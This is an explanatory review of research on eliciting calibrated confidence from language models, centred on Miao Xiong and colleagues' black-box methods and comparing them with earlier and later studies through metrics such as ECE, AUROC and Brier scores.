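# Miao Xiong's work on confidence elicitation and what it means for honest language models

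## What had earlier papers shown about whether language models know how sure to be?

Confidence elicitation is the task of getting a language model to report how likely its answer is to be right. A model can give a wrong date as fluently as a correct one, so a reader who cannot check the answer has little to judge it by. A probability beside the answer would help if it matched how often the model is right. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested whether models can supply such a probability when given only text prompts, and found that they mostly state 80% to 100% whether or not they are right.

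Three papers slightly older than Miao Xiong's 2024 paper had more hopeful results. One trained a model to state its confidence, another measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities, and the third asked the model to give its confidence as a number.

### Calibration and failure prediction

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of all the answers it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. Put exactly, among answers with confidence p, the share of right answers equals p, for every p from 0 to 1. No finite test can check every p, so researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

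ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A model that puts 90% on every answer and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0.4. The score depends somewhat on how researchers group answers by confidence, so it is better for comparing methods within one paper than for comparing results across papers.

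*Failure prediction* is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence, which calibration does not measure. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

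A model can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. If it answers ten questions, gets seven right, and writes "70%" beside every answer, all ten answers fall into one group with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the AUROC is 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one, and the model's confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. If it instead wrote 100% beside the right answers and 80% beside the wrong ones, the AUROC would be 1, but the ECE would rise to 0.24 because none of the answers marked 80% is right.

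The *Brier score* is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. A model that always writes "50%" scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for the results below.

Methods also differ in what information they use from the model. *White-box* methods use the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or its activations, which are the intermediate values of its computation. *Black-box* methods use only the model's text output. One black-box method uses the model's *stated confidence*, a number or phrase it writes about its own answer (the papers call this verbalized confidence). In another, *sampling consistency*, a researcher asks the same question many times and takes the share of answers that agree. Black-box methods matter in practice because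 companies sell access to many models through interfaces that return only text. Another reason to look beyond token probabilities is that they measure how well a word fits its context, not whether a claim is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word is likely given the words before it but the claim is false.

### Training a model to state its confidence

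In May 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans reported in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* what they believed was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. The subject was arithmetic, where GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not produce good calibration.

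Training a model to state its confidence requires a correct confidence for each example. No such labels existed, so Lin and colleagues made them from GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question. They divided their arithmetic tasks into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each. If it got 19% of a sub-task right, they labeled every example from that sub-task "19%".

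Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is crude. In one of their sample prompts, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, with a confidence of 19%. An easy problem like 10 × 10 could get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model. The model therefore learns from the labels how hard a type of question is, and only indirectly how likely a particular answer is to be right. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples because beyond that point GPT-3 fitted the labels more closely without getting better at predicting whether individual answers were right. *ConfTuner* (2025), which Xiong co-wrote, avoided such labels by using a training objective that directly rewards accurate stated confidence.

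Lin and colleagues tested whether the skill carried over to questions unlike those in the training set. They trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy across question types was 21%, and tested it on two other sets. One had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, and GPT-3's median accuracy there was 65%. The other had multiplication and division, where GPT-3 was even less accurate than on the training questions. The table gives the squared error, which is the Brier score times 100.

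| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, as a number | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Stated confidence, as one of five words | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| One constant for all questions, fitted on the training set | 34.1 | 15.3 |

On questions with several right answers, stated numbers did clearly better than token probabilities. Part of the difference comes from a weakness in using an answer's probability to measure confidence. A model asked for any number below 100 can spread its probability over dozens of correct replies, so the one it writes gets a low probability even when the model could hardly go wrong. The trained probability of "True" avoids this problem but still scored 33.7, which Lin and colleagues attributed to overfitting. On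 multiplication and division, token probabilities did much better than stated numbers, which did no better than giving the same confidence every time.

The advantage of stated numbers over token probabilities also depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, the error of stated numbers on questions with several right answers rose to 36.3, while the error of token probabilities stayed at 37.4. They attribute the rise to GPT-3 being wrong so often in the new training set that it contained hardly any labels above 50%, while most of the test questions required such values. The fine-tuned model seemed to write only the exact percentages that had appeared in training.

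Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 had learned something about its own uncertainty or just a rule of thumb such as "big numbers are hard". They fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format, and compared it with the confidence GPT-3 stated in words. On multiplication and division, the simple model did clearly worse (17.7 against 12.7, where lower is better). On questions with several right answers, the gap was tiny (29.7 against 29.0), so the rule of thumb is hard to exclude there, although a separate measure of calibration error did favour GPT-3's stated confidence (24.0 against 31.2). An experiment without fine-tuning gives better evidence. With 50 labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning, and 50 examples seem too few to teach it new features of arithmetic problems, so it probably had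 those features already. However, this experiment averaged over the model's five most likely confidence tokens, so it did not test only what the model writes.

Lin and colleagues tested one model on one subject. They left open whether the result holds for history or biology, for chat or long answers, and for other models.

### Reading confidence from a model's probabilities

Two months later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured confidence using probabilities computed by the model. They worked at Anthropic and tested the company's own models, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants.

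Calibration depended heavily on question format. Kadavath and colleagues gave each question lettered options and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. A letter is a single token with no paraphrases, whereas a model that sees no options may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer. With lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

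Calibration was also fragile. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and worsened calibration, and even the largest model picked that option too rarely. Comparing concrete options is evidently easier for the models than judging whether any of them is right.

To measure that judgement, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True). The model first answers an open question, then receives a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer, and a choice between (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model puts on "True". The researchers tried this on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming and filling in a missing word. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general, and the advantage was greater for larger models. The probabilities were well calibrated only when the prompt contained around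 20 examples from the same task. Models also had more trouble judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it finds plausible.

Models judged their own answers better when they were shown more of their own attempts. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to a question and listed them all before asking the model whether a particular one was true. For the third US president, the list might be James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. Performance rose markedly on tasks with short answers and less on mathematics and code, where answers are long. The list shows the model which answers recur, which is roughly the information an outside observer would get from sampling consistency.

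In a further experiment, Kadavath and colleagues removed the proposed answer and trained an extra output on the model to predict P(IK), the probability of "I know", before the model answered. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. Its predictions also changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

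The calibration did not hold on new tasks. The predictor trained on trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, higher than on trivia, but a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.042 for a predictor whose training had included arithmetic. It ranked the questions well, but its probabilities were inaccurate. On the missing-word task it almost always gave low probabilities and had a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than a constant 50% would have had. Including that task in the training lowered the score to 0.108.

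Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for any model. They trained predictors for two models of equal size that had learned from different text, then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other did. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. So some of the signal is specific to the model, but a difference of six or seven points is small, and most of the signal could reflect general difficulty.

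In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested assistants trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a stage that rewards answers people prefer. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, because RLHF concentrates probability on whichever reply earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. At 2.5, a split of 99% to 1% between two options becomes roughly 86% to 14%. That the same setting worked on all three tests suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence more than it had scrambled it. They warned that heavier RLHF training might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

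"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports almost no measurements of stated confidence. The researchers tried a version of the "I know" predictor in which the model wrote its confidence as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Early runs showed no major gains on new tasks, and they set the method aside, though they thought it was worth returning to.

### Asking for a number

A year later the most widely used models were RLHF assistants, and many of their interfaces did not reveal token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (May 2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked five of these models to state their confidence, without any further training. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA.

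Some of their prompts were one-stage, meaning the model gives its guess and a probability in the same reply. Others were two-stage, meaning the model first gives only its guess, and a second message asks how likely that guess is to be right. Either kind can also be a *Top-K prompt*, which asks for K guesses with a probability for each and counts the guess with the highest probability as the answer. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

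Tian and colleagues could not see the models' own probabilities, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer. They therefore compared stated confidence with sampling consistency, both black-box methods. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
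| GPT-3.5, one guess, one stage | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, one guess, two stages | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| GPT-3.5, four guesses, one stage | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-3.5, four guesses, two stages | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4, ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one guess, one stage | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four guesses, one stage | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

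Stated confidence beat the ten-sample estimate nearly everywhere, which is the paper's main claim, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt asked for one guess and its confidence together, the error fell by half or more on trivia but barely changed on science questions. Asking GPT-3.5 for its confidence in a second message made the stated confidence worse than the sampling estimate on SciQ. Most of the improvement on SciQ and TruthfulQA came from asking for four guesses. Even then, the ECE on TruthfulQA was about 0.2, which means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not help.

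Results for the other models were more mixed. Claude 2 did about as well as GPT-3.5. Claude 1 stated its confidence less reliably, and when it gave one guess, its error on SciQ was 0.265, compared with 0.216 from sampling. Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only model with open weights, improved on only some measures.

Better calibration did little to improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues do not report AUROC. Their closest measure is the model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, going from ten samples to four guesses cut the ECE by three quarters but raised this measure only from 0.752 to 0.763. For GPT-4, the measure fell from 0.820 to 0.815. The confidence scores had moved closer to the average accuracy, as in the example of the model that always writes "70%", but a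 user could not use them to identify wrong answers much better than before.

All the questions called for short factual answers. Tian and colleagues say that reasoning, arithmetic and longer texts still need study. Xiong and colleagues, working at the same time, ran most of their tests on reasoning and arithmetic.

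## What did Xiong and colleagues test, and why does their result look worse?

Xiong and colleagues wanted to compare black-box methods systematically, so they split each method into three parts: a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence, a way of sampling several responses to the same question, and a rule for combining the responses into a single confidence. A researcher can then change one part and hold the others fixed.

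### Prompts, samples and rules for combining them

Xiong and colleagues tested five prompts. The plain prompt asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without any explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step before answering, and the multi-step prompt also asks for a confidence in each step. The Top-K prompt is from Tian and colleagues. Self-probing uses a second query to ask the model how likely an answer it has already given is to be right.

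Xiong and colleagues sampled responses in three ways. Self-random sampling repeats the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, so the answers vary by chance. A second method rewords the prompt each time. Misleading sampling adds a hint, such as "I vaguely remember the answer is" followed by a randomly generated answer, to see whether the model keeps its own answer. In most experiments, they drew five responses per question. Drawing more helped, but with diminishing returns.

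The simplest rule for combining responses is consistency, the share that give the answer in question. Avg-Conf weights each response by the confidence the model stated with it:

Consistency = responses that give the answer ÷ all responses

Avg-Conf = summed confidence of responses that give the answer ÷ summed confidence of all responses

Suppose five samples answer 35, 35, 35, 40 and 42, with confidences of 90, 90, 80, 95 and 85. The consistency of 35 is 3/5, or 0.60, and its Avg-Conf is 260/440, or 0.59. The two are close because Avg-Conf uses only the relative sizes of the confidences, which are similar here. If all five confidences lie between 80 and 100, three matching answers always give an Avg-Conf between about 0.55 and 0.65. Equal overconfidence about every answer therefore does little harm to this measure, but the confidences also add little information.

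Pair-Rank uses the ranked lists of guesses that a Top-K prompt produces. It assumes that each possible answer has a fixed probability P, and that the model fills a list by drawing answers from P without repeating any. Take two answers, u and v, and find the first place in a list where either appears. If the answers still available at that point have a total probability of R, the chance of drawing u is P(u)/R and the chance of drawing v is P(v)/R. Given that the draw is one of the two, R cancels:

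P(u before v) = P(u) ÷ (P(u) + P(v))

If 35 has a probability of 0.6 and 40 has 0.2, then 35 should rank above 40 in three quarters of the lists. Pair-Rank finds the probabilities that make the observed orderings most likely. With only two candidate answers, and 35 ahead in four lists out of five, the best fit gives 35 a probability of 0.8. The formula uses only the order of the guesses, not the percentages beside them.

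### The plain prompt

The eight datasets cover arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), commonsense (StrategyQA and Sports Understanding), symbolic reasoning (Date Understanding and Object Counting), professional law and business ethics. The plain prompt is the only one with results for all five models on all eight datasets:

| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
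| Vicuna (13 billion parameters) | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

The stated confidences were multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%, and many wrong answers came with 100%. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in training text, so Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the way people write about confidence. They did not test that explanation. They also told GPT-3.5 that it was "a cautious GPT" or "a confident GPT", but the ECE was almost the same, at 0.281 for the cautious version and 0.274 for the confident one.

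Stronger models were better calibrated, but even GPT-4 was poor at failure prediction. Xiong and colleagues describe the rise in AUROC from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as an improvement of about 22%. Since guessing already scores 0.5, the margin above chance is more informative, and it rose from 0.013 for GPT-3 to 0.127 for GPT-4.

The ban on explanations makes some of these results look worse than they would in ordinary use. GPT-3.5 solved 28% of the GSM8K problems with the plain prompt and 80% when it could write out its reasoning, which few users would forbid on a problem with several steps. Still, a well-calibrated model would have reported lower confidence when it had to answer at once, and GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.66.

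### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

For GPT-3.5, the paper gives accuracy and ECE under three of the prompts:

| Dataset | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28%, 0.66 | 80%, 0.10 | 23%, 0.20 |
| Date Understanding | 47%, 0.48 | 73%, 0.23 | 33%, 0.26 |
| StrategyQA | 66%, 0.26 | 68%, 0.22 | 61%, 0.14 |
| Professional law | 46%, 0.44 | 52%, 0.37 | 42%, 0.17 |
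| Business ethics | 67%, 0.23 | 61%, 0.30 | 67%, 0.12 |

Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the ECE wherever it raised accuracy. On business ethics, where accuracy fell by six points, the ECE rose by seven. The stated confidence hardly changed. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives the average confidence. That sum is between 89% and 96% on every dataset for both the plain and the chain-of-thought prompts.

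GPT-4 on GSM8K is the extreme case. With chain-of-thought, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064. Because every answer had the same confidence, the AUROC was 0.5. With the plain prompt, GPT-4's ECE on these problems was 0.310, but its AUROC was 0.810, the highest of any model on any dataset. Chain-of-thought therefore made GPT-4 far more accurate and better calibrated, but made its stated confidence useless for finding the remaining errors.

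Xiong and colleagues make this point, and say that Top-K also reduces ECE largely by raising accuracy. But with Top-K, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell on four datasets and stayed the same on the fifth, while its ECE fell on all five, so the model must have stated lower confidence. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so on GSM8K it was at most 42%. Average AUROC across the five datasets also rose, from about 0.56 to 0.65. Another table lists a much higher ECE for Top-K on GSM8K and Date Understanding (0.398 and 0.401), but even those values imply lower confidence than with the plain prompt.

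Top-K was the best prompt for GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, self-probing gave the most consistent improvement. No prompt was best everywhere.

### Several responses instead of one

The paper's most striking result came from sampling. On GSM8K, with chain-of-thought prompts, GPT-3.5's AUROC rose from 0.548 using one stated confidence to 0.927 using the consistency of five responses. Arithmetic suits this method because a mistaken calculation can end in almost any number, so wrong answers tend to differ. On StrategyQA, where each question is yes-or-no and has only one wrong answer, the AUROC rose only from 0.598 to 0.608.

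Xiong and colleagues conclude that consistency works better than a single stated confidence. It does when the stated confidence comes from chain-of-thought prompting: the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.73 for consistency and 0.56 for stated confidence. Its advantage over Top-K comes mostly from GSM8K. With that dataset, the averages were 0.73 for consistency and 0.65 for Top-K; without it, they were 0.68 and 0.67. The average ECE was 0.187 for consistency and either 0.178 or 0.246 for Top-K, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. Consistency also takes five times as many queries.

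Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4, Top-K prompts and six datasets to compare the rules for combining responses. They report that the best methods can reduce ECE to 0.028, but that figure is for Pair-Rank on Sports Understanding alone. Pair-Rank's ECE was 0.153 on professional law and averaged 0.069, still clearly better than the 0.120 average for consistency.

The evidence for Avg-Conf is weaker. The paper reports an average ECE of 0.148, but the six values in the same row average 0.115. Either the average or at least one of the values is wrong, and a single value printed 0.20 too low would explain the difference. So Avg-Conf was at best slightly better calibrated than consistency and may have been worse. Its average AUROC was the same as consistency's, 0.669. It beat consistency on five of the six datasets but scored 0.41 on GSM8K, so wrong answers there tended to get higher confidence than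 right ones. On GPT-3.5 it helped a little, raising the average AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745 and lowering the ECE from 0.187 to 0.148.

Xiong and colleagues recommend Top-K prompts with self-random sampling. They suggest combining the responses with Pair-Rank when the exact probability matters, as in estimating risk, and with Avg-Conf for finding errors. Their results support Pair-Rank for calibration but don't show that Avg-Conf is better for finding errors, since Pair-Rank had a slightly higher average AUROC on GPT-4 (0.676). On professional law, no rule scored above 0.68. They treat the success of both rules as evidence that stated confidence adds something to consistency, but Pair-Rank does not use the stated percentages.

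Xiong and colleagues also call the gap between white-box and black-box methods narrow, citing AUROCs of 0.605 and 0.522. Chance is 0.5, so the white-box methods beat it by 0.105 and the black-box methods by 0.022, nearly a fivefold difference. Both AUROCs are too low to be much use. They come from GPT-3, which had the worst average ECE and AUROC with the plain prompt, so they are weak evidence of how much GPT-4's internal probabilities would have added.

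### Why the earlier papers look more hopeful

For GPT-4, the results of Tian and colleagues are no better on average. When they asked it for one guess and a probability, the average ECE over their three datasets was 0.19, against 0.18 for Xiong and colleagues' plain prompt. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and Tian and colleagues don't make clear whether they squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy. But it shows that the hopeful impression comes largely from TriviaQA, the only one of the three datasets on which GPT-4 was well calibrated with that prompt. For GPT-3.5 the difference is larger, 0.23 for Tian and colleagues against 0.38 for Xiong and colleagues. The type of task probably matters here, because solving a word problem usually takes written working and recalling a fact doesn't.

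The two papers also judged success differently. Tian and colleagues tested whether stated confidence was better calibrated than an estimate from ten samples, and reported that it often halved the error. Xiong and colleagues counted an ECE above 0.25 or an AUROC below 0.6 as a serious shortfall, so a method could halve a large error and still fall short by their standard.

Both papers measure failure prediction by the area under a curve, but the measure that Tian and colleagues used, unlike Xiong and colleagues' AUROC, rises with the model's overall accuracy. If a model gets 90% of questions right and assigns its confidence at random, it scores about 0.9 on Tian's measure and 0.5 on AUROC. GPT-4's scores of about 0.94 on TriviaQA therefore partly reflect its accuracy on those questions, and are not comparable with the 0.627 above.

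Asking for several guesses (Top-K) improved calibration in both papers. Their results seem to conflict on chain-of-thought, which made no noticeable difference to calibration for Tian and colleagues but reduced ECE for Xiong and colleagues. The likely reason is that written reasoning improves accuracy greatly on word problems and much less on trivia. If confidence stays near 90% on both, ECE will fall only on the word problems.

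It is harder to explain why sampling did worse than stated confidence in Tian and colleagues' paper but better in Xiong and colleagues'. The kind of mistake may be part of the explanation. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in sample after sample, so its answers will be consistent but wrong, whereas arithmetic errors tend to vary. The prompts also differed. Top-K is the better comparison for Tian and colleagues' best results, and with that prompt consistency had no clear advantage in calibration.

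Prompt wording may explain some of the remaining difference. Tian and colleagues asked for a "best guess" and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, while Xiong and colleagues' plain prompt asks for an "answer" and a confidence in percent. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, tested prompts from both papers, along with their own, on 11 models and ten datasets. They found that the reliability of stated confidence depended strongly on how they asked for it, and they suggest that this is why the papers disagree. But none of their datasets focuses on arithmetic word problems, as GSM8K does, so they could say little about how much of the disagreement comes from the task.

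*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence is fairly stable when a prompt's scale or vocabulary changes, though less so in smaller models. This is compatible with the explanation above, because the paper describes stability in terms of correlation. If new wording lowered every confidence by 20 points, the correlation would be perfect, but the ECE could change a great deal.

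Kadavath and colleagues differed mainly in method, using internal probabilities and putting solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, their calibration was also poor, but P(True) usually lay close to 50% rather than near 100%. The examples improved calibration more than they improved AUROC. Self-probing uses almost the same question as P(True), but takes the answer from the model's text and gives no examples.

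Tian and colleagues also tried a version of P(True) on GPT-3.5, estimating the probability of "True" from repeated samples. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.164, compared with 0.068 for a stated number, so the method did not carry over well to an assistant whose output is only text. Researchers need to run both methods on the same models to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) does this for P(True) and stated percentages, using base and instruction-tuned versions. Later summaries sometimes miss the distinction between internal probabilities and stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Kadavath and colleagues' paper among those that found systematic overconfidence, although its main results concerned internal probabilities and were mostly favourable.

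Lin and colleagues got their good results by training GPT-3, which they had expected to be necessary. When they instead put only a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was visibly uncalibrated, and it began to improve at about 25 examples. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3 no examples and no training, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. The two results are compatible, because GPT-3 may have had usable information about its own accuracy that a plain request for a percentage did not bring out.

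## How has the paper been used since, and does its finding still hold?

Later researchers have cited the work of Xiong and colleagues as evidence that models are overconfident, borrowed its prompts and measures, and used it as a baseline for new methods. Those who cite it as evidence may not have tested for overconfidence themselves. A fair comparison with a new method would use the whole recommended method, which is to prompt with Top-K, take several samples, and combine them with Avg-Conf or Pair-Rank.

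### Citation, protocol and baseline

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, cite the paper for the difficulty models have in expressing uncertainty, then run their own test. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, short stories about hidden objects. If a pencil is in the red, white or blue box and the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If the story rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. When the story left the location open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could write "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. The 80% figure fits the earlier finding, but in this task the model gave its score without first writing an answer, so a 5 could also mean that the story clearly left the question open.

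Yang and colleagues reused the paper's prompts when they compared prompt wordings. *ConfTuner* uses only the paper's evaluation method, citing it among others for measuring both ECE and AUROC.

Studies that use the paper as a baseline often test a simpler method than it recommended. *Calibration Is Not Enough*, for example, compares ten ways of estimating confidence and credits stated confidence to both Tian and Xiong, but its version only asks the model how certain it is. It leaves out methods based on repeated samples because its own measures already compare several answers to the same question.

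The baseline in *ConfTuner* comes closer to the full combination. Xiong and three co-authors prompted each model three times for several guesses with confidences, then averaged the confidences. This covers Top-K and repeated sampling. But the average, as they describe it, ignores whether the three responses agree, and both recommended rules rely on agreement. The baseline barely reduced average ECE, from 0.277 to 0.276 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.378 to 0.360 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.439 to 0.417 on Ministral 8B. A method that beats this baseline may still do worse than the full combination.

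### Small open models

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with ten options. They used five versions of the prompt, with 500 questions for each, and asked for the models' confidence in a follow-up message. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher, or about 85% to 98% on average. They were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

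Stated confidence was roughly as well calibrated as the models' token probabilities on four easier tests, but much worse on MMLU-Pro. For Llama 3.2 3B, the expected calibration error was 0.085 for token probabilities and 0.625 for stated confidence. So the gap between white-box and black-box methods, which Xiong and colleagues called narrow, can be wide for calibration in small models.

Faulty scoring can also make a model look overconfident. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored multiple-choice answers by the first character the model wrote. When a prompt asked for reasoning first, this cut apparent accuracy on a set of science questions by 72% to 88%, because the first character usually belonged to a word like "The". They scored MMLU-Pro the same way, so those accuracies may also be too low, though probably not by enough to explain gaps of 60 points. Some replies also lacked a usable confidence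 score. With one rewording, Mistral 7B gave one for fewer than 5% of questions on three of the five datasets.

### Larger and newer models

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical multiple-choice questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics from 2024 and 2025 (AIME). None of the models were from late 2026. The standard prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level together. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for six of the larger models.

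| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21%, 0.705 | 91%, 0.035 | 12%, 0.738 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19%, 0.681 | 84%, 0.036 | 8%, 0.528 |
| Grok-3 | 33%, 0.601 | 91%, 0.059 | 55%, 0.268 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30%, 0.527 | 92%, 0.026 | 67%, 0.176 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18%, 0.490 | 92%, 0.033 | 65%, 0.242 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12%, 0.585 | 91%, 0.026 | 75%, 0.072 |

Calibration on MedQA was good in large part because accuracy was high. Adding GPT-4o's accuracy to its ECE gives 92%, 95% and 86% on the three tests, so its average confidence probably stayed near 90% while its accuracy ranged from 12% to 91%. GPT-3.5 had shown the same pattern in 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 stated lower confidence on SimpleQA, averaging at most 67%, but it answered only 18% of the questions correctly.

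Wu and colleagues also measured whether a user could act on the confidence. Suppose the user accepts an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns 0, and a wrong one costs t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 90%, one mistake therefore cancels nine right answers. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) of an answer with confidence s:

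Right answer: s

Wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. On SimpleQA, all twelve models scored below zero, the score a user would get by rejecting every answer. Asking for three guesses raised the scores of all five models the researchers tried it on, including Llama 3.3, which went from −2.97 to −0.25. This supports the Top-K part of Xiong and colleagues' advice, but all five scores were still negative.

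The researchers then used questions with known answers to correct the stated confidences. Llama's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.681 to 0.015, and its BAS rose to 0.024. But giving every answer the same confidence of 19.4%, Llama's overall accuracy, would have produced a BAS of about 0.020. The correction removed the overconfidence but left the stated confidences almost useless for choosing which answers to trust.

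Two newer models did far better on trivia. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, with an ECE below 0.05 for both. Agreement with three further samples had an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790, whereas Xiong and colleagues found that agreement did better than stated confidence on word problems. One reason is that the models repeated their misconceptions. All three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Another is that agreement with three samples can take only four values, which produces many ties.

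These AUROCs are rough because there were so few errors. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand only the answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, so their corrections could only raise accuracy. Stated confidence was still sensitive to wording. When they reworded the question about the same answers without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of the confidences crossed an 80% threshold.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) tested stronger models on much less material. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The youngest wrote the most formal answer. In just over 1,000 sessions, six models had to match each answer to an age and gender and state their confidence. Guessing would get a third of the matches right. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the basic version of the task,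 while the correlation between confidence and correctness combines four versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

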